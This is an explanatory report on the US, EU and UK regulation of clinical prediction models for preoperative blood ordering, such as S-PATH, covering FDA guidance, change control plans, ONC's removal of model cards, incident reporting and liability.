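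Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not defined when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". This is a problem for blood orders because clinicians disagree about how much risk justifies a test. A developer could reduce the problem by showing the risk beside several possible orders, since the FDA accepts lists of options.

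Whether the FDA regulates a model also depends on timing. One of its examples of software it will leave alone estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help with planning. It would still regulate a model that used near real-time measurements to predict death during surgery or in hospital and guide immediate action. Similarly, it would leave alone a model that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event, but would regulate one that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours.

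S-PATH predicts transfusion during surgery. When a clinic runs it two weeks before the operation, its use resembles the transplant example. If the hospital runs it again the evening before, the predicted event is less than 24 hours away, and the same code could count as a regulated device. Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear how far ahead a prediction must be made, and Covington notes that the FDA has still not said which decisions are time-critical. The online tool by Li and colleagues, which advises on transfusion during surgery, would almost certainly be a device if someone offered it to American hospitals.

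The FDA mentions only in a footnote that even software meeting all four criteria is not excluded from device rules if it is used in the "manufacture and transfusion of blood and blood components" to help prevent disease. This clearly covers the programs that blood banks use to check compatibility and release units. A model that decides how many units to crossmatch is closer to transfusion than one that recommends a type and screen, which happens before anyone has chosen a unit for the patient. The footnote does not settle either case, so a hospital should ask the vendor for its legal position in writing.

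For software to meet the last criterion in the table, the FDA recommends that developers explain the inputs, the data behind the model and the validation results in plain language. It also recommends that the display flag missing or unexpected values for the individual patient. That would have helped the Singapore clinicians who could not see what CARES-ML had used. But the recommendation on validation does not name any measures, so a developer could follow it by reporting an AUROC and leaving out calibration.

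In practice, the FDA is unlikely to examine a preoperative transfusion model before hospitals use it. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), software that "lacks verification and validation" still counts as a device. But if the FDA does not review the software, someone else has to notice that the validation is missing. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they also warn that risk scores may endanger patients if developers have not validated them properly.

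### Plans for later changes

If a model does need FDA authorisation, its maker may later want to recalibrate it. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024, lets the maker get certain changes authorised in advance. The plan must include a description of the modifications, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact (Jha, *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*). It covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and any such change left out of the plan still needs one. The guidance also deals with labelling and quality systems (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

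For a transfusion model, a plan might look like this:

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Description | Shift every patient's log odds by one number, with no new inputs |
| Protocol | Estimate the shift from at least 64 transfused patients, test it on later patients, and restore the old version if calibration is worse |
| Impact assessment | State which patients would no longer be flagged, and how many of them would be likely to need blood |

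The impact assessment is the part that protects patients. If the update halves the predicted odds and the hospital keeps a 5% threshold, the model will no longer recommend a test for anyone whose old predicted risk was between 5% and about 9.5%. That is correct if the old odds were twice as high as they should have been, but not if transfusions fell because the model prompted treatment.

Hospitals update S-PATH's predictions by recalculating their transfusion rates for each procedure, so a maker writing such a plan would have to decide whether to include these updates. The maker could argue that they are new data and not a change to the model, but they affect patients in much the same way as recalibration does. Including them would be safer. A model under enforcement discretion needs no plan, so its maker could change it at any time without telling the FDA.

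### What vendors of record systems must disclose

ONC's rules required disclosure, not approval. ONC (2024) revised its certification criteria for decision support, and since January 2025 certified record systems that offer a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the change, lists these facts, which include who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. People often call such a summary a model card.

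ONC removed the model card requirement in a rule known as HTI-5, which it finalised on 26 October 2026. The rule also ends vendors' duties to manage the risks of these tools and to keep the information up to date, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* describes the original proposal to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven.

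GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the rule's main effective date as 28 December 2026, so as of early December vendors still have to provide the 31 facts. Hospitals have about three weeks left to save copies.

Developers will still have to provide some of the same information for their software to be exempt from device rules. The table compares the 31 facts, as Nonalgorithmic summarises them, with what the FDA recommends that developers explain to clinicians.

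| Information about the model | ONC requirement until 28 December 2026 | FDA recommendation for non-device software |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and patients | Yes | Yes |
| Data behind the model | Yes | Yes |
| Validation results | Yes | Yes |
| Who paid for it | Yes | No |
| Plan for maintenance and monitoring | Yes | No |

Nonalgorithmic argues that for many tools outside FDA review, only the federal rule against discrimination will remain. This slightly overstates the gap, because a vendor that gives clinicians no basis for reviewing its advice does not qualify for the device exemption. But nobody routinely checks whether vendors qualify. The FDA's list also omits the monitoring plan, which the hospital needs most after launch.

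The old duty applied only to developers of certified record software, so it never required the university team behind S-PATH to publish anything, although the team did.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption like the American one for advice that a doctor can review. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess it before sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. Once the software is on sale, the manufacturer must collect data on how it performs, correct faults and report serious incidents.

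A hospital can build a model for its own patients without involving a notified body, but it must have a quality system, make a public declaration, explain why no equivalent product on the market would be suitable, and review its experience with the model. A European hospital that downloaded S-PATH's code and connected it to live records would probably have to meet these conditions, because no manufacturer would be responsible for the software.

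The EU's AI Act classes AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment as high-risk and adds duties for them. Hospitals will have to monitor these devices, put trained people in charge of oversight and keep the logs under their control. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2027 as the start date for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028. For a transfusion model, the delay would mainly postpone the hospital's duty to monitor it, because device law already requires the manufacturer to do so.

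Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Since June 2025, device makers in Great Britain have had to follow stricter rules on monitoring after sale, including reporting most serious incidents within 15 days. NHS safety standards in England also require hospitals that install health software to have a clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards. An obvious hazard to log would be a failure of the haematocrit feed that causes the model to treat anaemic patients as healthy.

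### Reports to blood safety schemes

Blood safety law covers harm to patients and donors, whatever software the hospital uses. British hospitals must report serious adverse reactions and events to the medicines regulator, the MHRA. They also report to SHOT, which accepts a wider range of cases, including delays and near misses. SHOT's annual reports have covered errors involving information technology, such as missing or ignored warning flags. In the United States, a hospital must notify the FDA as soon as possible of a death caused by a transfusion complication, and send a written report within seven days.

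These schemes would pick up some consequences of a bad prediction and miss others:

- If inflated risks lead a hospital to reserve thousands of units that nobody uses, no patient has a reaction and there is nothing to report.
- If one of those units goes to a frail patient who develops circulatory overload, staff report the reaction. They may not know that a prediction influenced the order weeks earlier.
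- If a model advises against a test and the patient bleeds while the laboratory looks for compatible blood, a British hospital can report a delayed transfusion. An American death of this kind may fall outside the FDA's rule, because the patient died for want of a transfusion and not from a complication of one.

An incident form with a box for software errors would help only if the person filling it in knew what the software had advised. Hospitals can provide that information themselves by attaching the stored prediction and the clinician's order to every transfusion incident report.

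### How many hospitals check

Nong and colleagues analysed the American Hospital Association's 2023 technology survey in *Health Affairs* in 2025. Of 2,425 hospitals, 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their record system. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. About a quarter of all the hospitals therefore used models without reporting a local test of accuracy.

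Even those percentages probably overstate how many hospitals monitor their models, because hospitals reported on their own practice and one that had checked a single model once could answer yes. The survey also predates the disclosure rule, so it can't show whether disclosing the 31 facts led more hospitals to test.

Accreditation could push hospitals to do more checking. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends testing AI tools locally, monitoring them after launch and reporting safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can't lose its accreditation for ignoring it.

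### Closed, open and in-house models

Who can find and correct a fault depends partly on who controls the code.

| | Closed commercial model | S-PATH | Model built in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can detect wrong risks | Vendor and hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| Who can trace the cause | Vendor, with the hospital's help on data feeds | Hospital, or anyone who reads the code | Hospital, while the developers still work there |
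| Who can correct it | Vendor, or the hospital if the contract allows | Hospital | Hospital |
| Who can compare many hospitals | Vendor | Researchers, if hospitals share data | Usually nobody |

Open code is less important for detecting a fault than for explaining it. A hospital can calculate an observed-to-expected ratio for a closed model if it can export the predictions. A ratio of 0.02 would mean that the predicted risks are about fifty times too high. To find out whether class weights caused the error, the hospital could check the training code if it were open, but would otherwise have to ask the maker. Published code would not have revealed the missing blood results in Boston, because that fault was probably in the hospital's data.

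Liability is harder to predict, since it depends on national law, the contract and the facts. Suppose a clinician accepts S-PATH's recommendation not to order a type and screen, and the patient turns out to have antibodies and bleeds to death. In an American court, the family would probably first sue the clinician and the hospital, which chose the threshold and decided to use the model. If the model were a commercial product, they might also sue the vendor. The vendor could argue that the clinician was responsible, because it had designed the software so that clinicians would not rely mainly on its recommendations, as the device exemption requires.

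A revised EU directive treats software as a product, so its maker can be liable for a defect without having been negligent. Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured patient may therefore have a claim against the maker of a closed model but not against a university that gave its code away.

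A hospital can settle much of this before it signs the purchase contract. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 facts into that contract and asking for them again with every update. For a transfusion model, the hospital should also ask for a calibration curve readable below 10%, notice of each new version, a copy of every prediction and permission to recalibrate. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get all of this from the company that runs its entire record system.

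### Lighter or stricter rules

The government justifies removing the model card by saying that clinicians seldom opened it, that compliance discouraged investment and that the FDA is responsible for the safety of algorithms. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also argues that lower barriers will bring in more competitors and leave developers more time for what providers need. It estimates savings of $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much disclosure cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents electronic health record vendors, welcomed several of the changes but didn't mention model cards.

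A better argument for light regulation is that hospitals without a transfusion model usually use an MSBOS, which no device regulator reviews and which called for far more tests than S-PATH at the 45 hospitals. If regulation made S-PATH too expensive to offer, hospitals would keep using the cruder method. Regulators reviewing a model before sale would also miss many of the faults described earlier, such as a haematocrit in the wrong units, because these arise only when a particular hospital connects the model to its records.

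Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the model card. Some said its real readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, which seems right. A clinician seeing a patient has no use for a description of the training data, but a purchasing committee can compare it with the hospital's own patients before anyone relies on the predictions.

Nonalgorithmic uses Medicare's trial of AI in deciding whether to approve treatments in advance as an example of what outside checking can reveal. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If the clinicians only added approvals, they approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. Insurance decisions are very different from blood orders, but a record of overrides would be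 equally useful for both.

The strongest reason to keep some duty on makers is that they can pool data from many hospitals. The small hospital in the previous section, with 18 transfused patients a year, would need about 22 years to reach the 400 expected transfusions needed to detect a 10% error. A maker supplying 50 hospitals of that size would reach 400 in less than six months. Only hospitals can check their own data feeds, but leaving all the monitoring to them would give it to those with the least data. Requiring makers to pool outcomes and tell every hospital using the model about a fault would cost much less than reviewing each model before sale, and it would help the hospitals least able to check for themselves.
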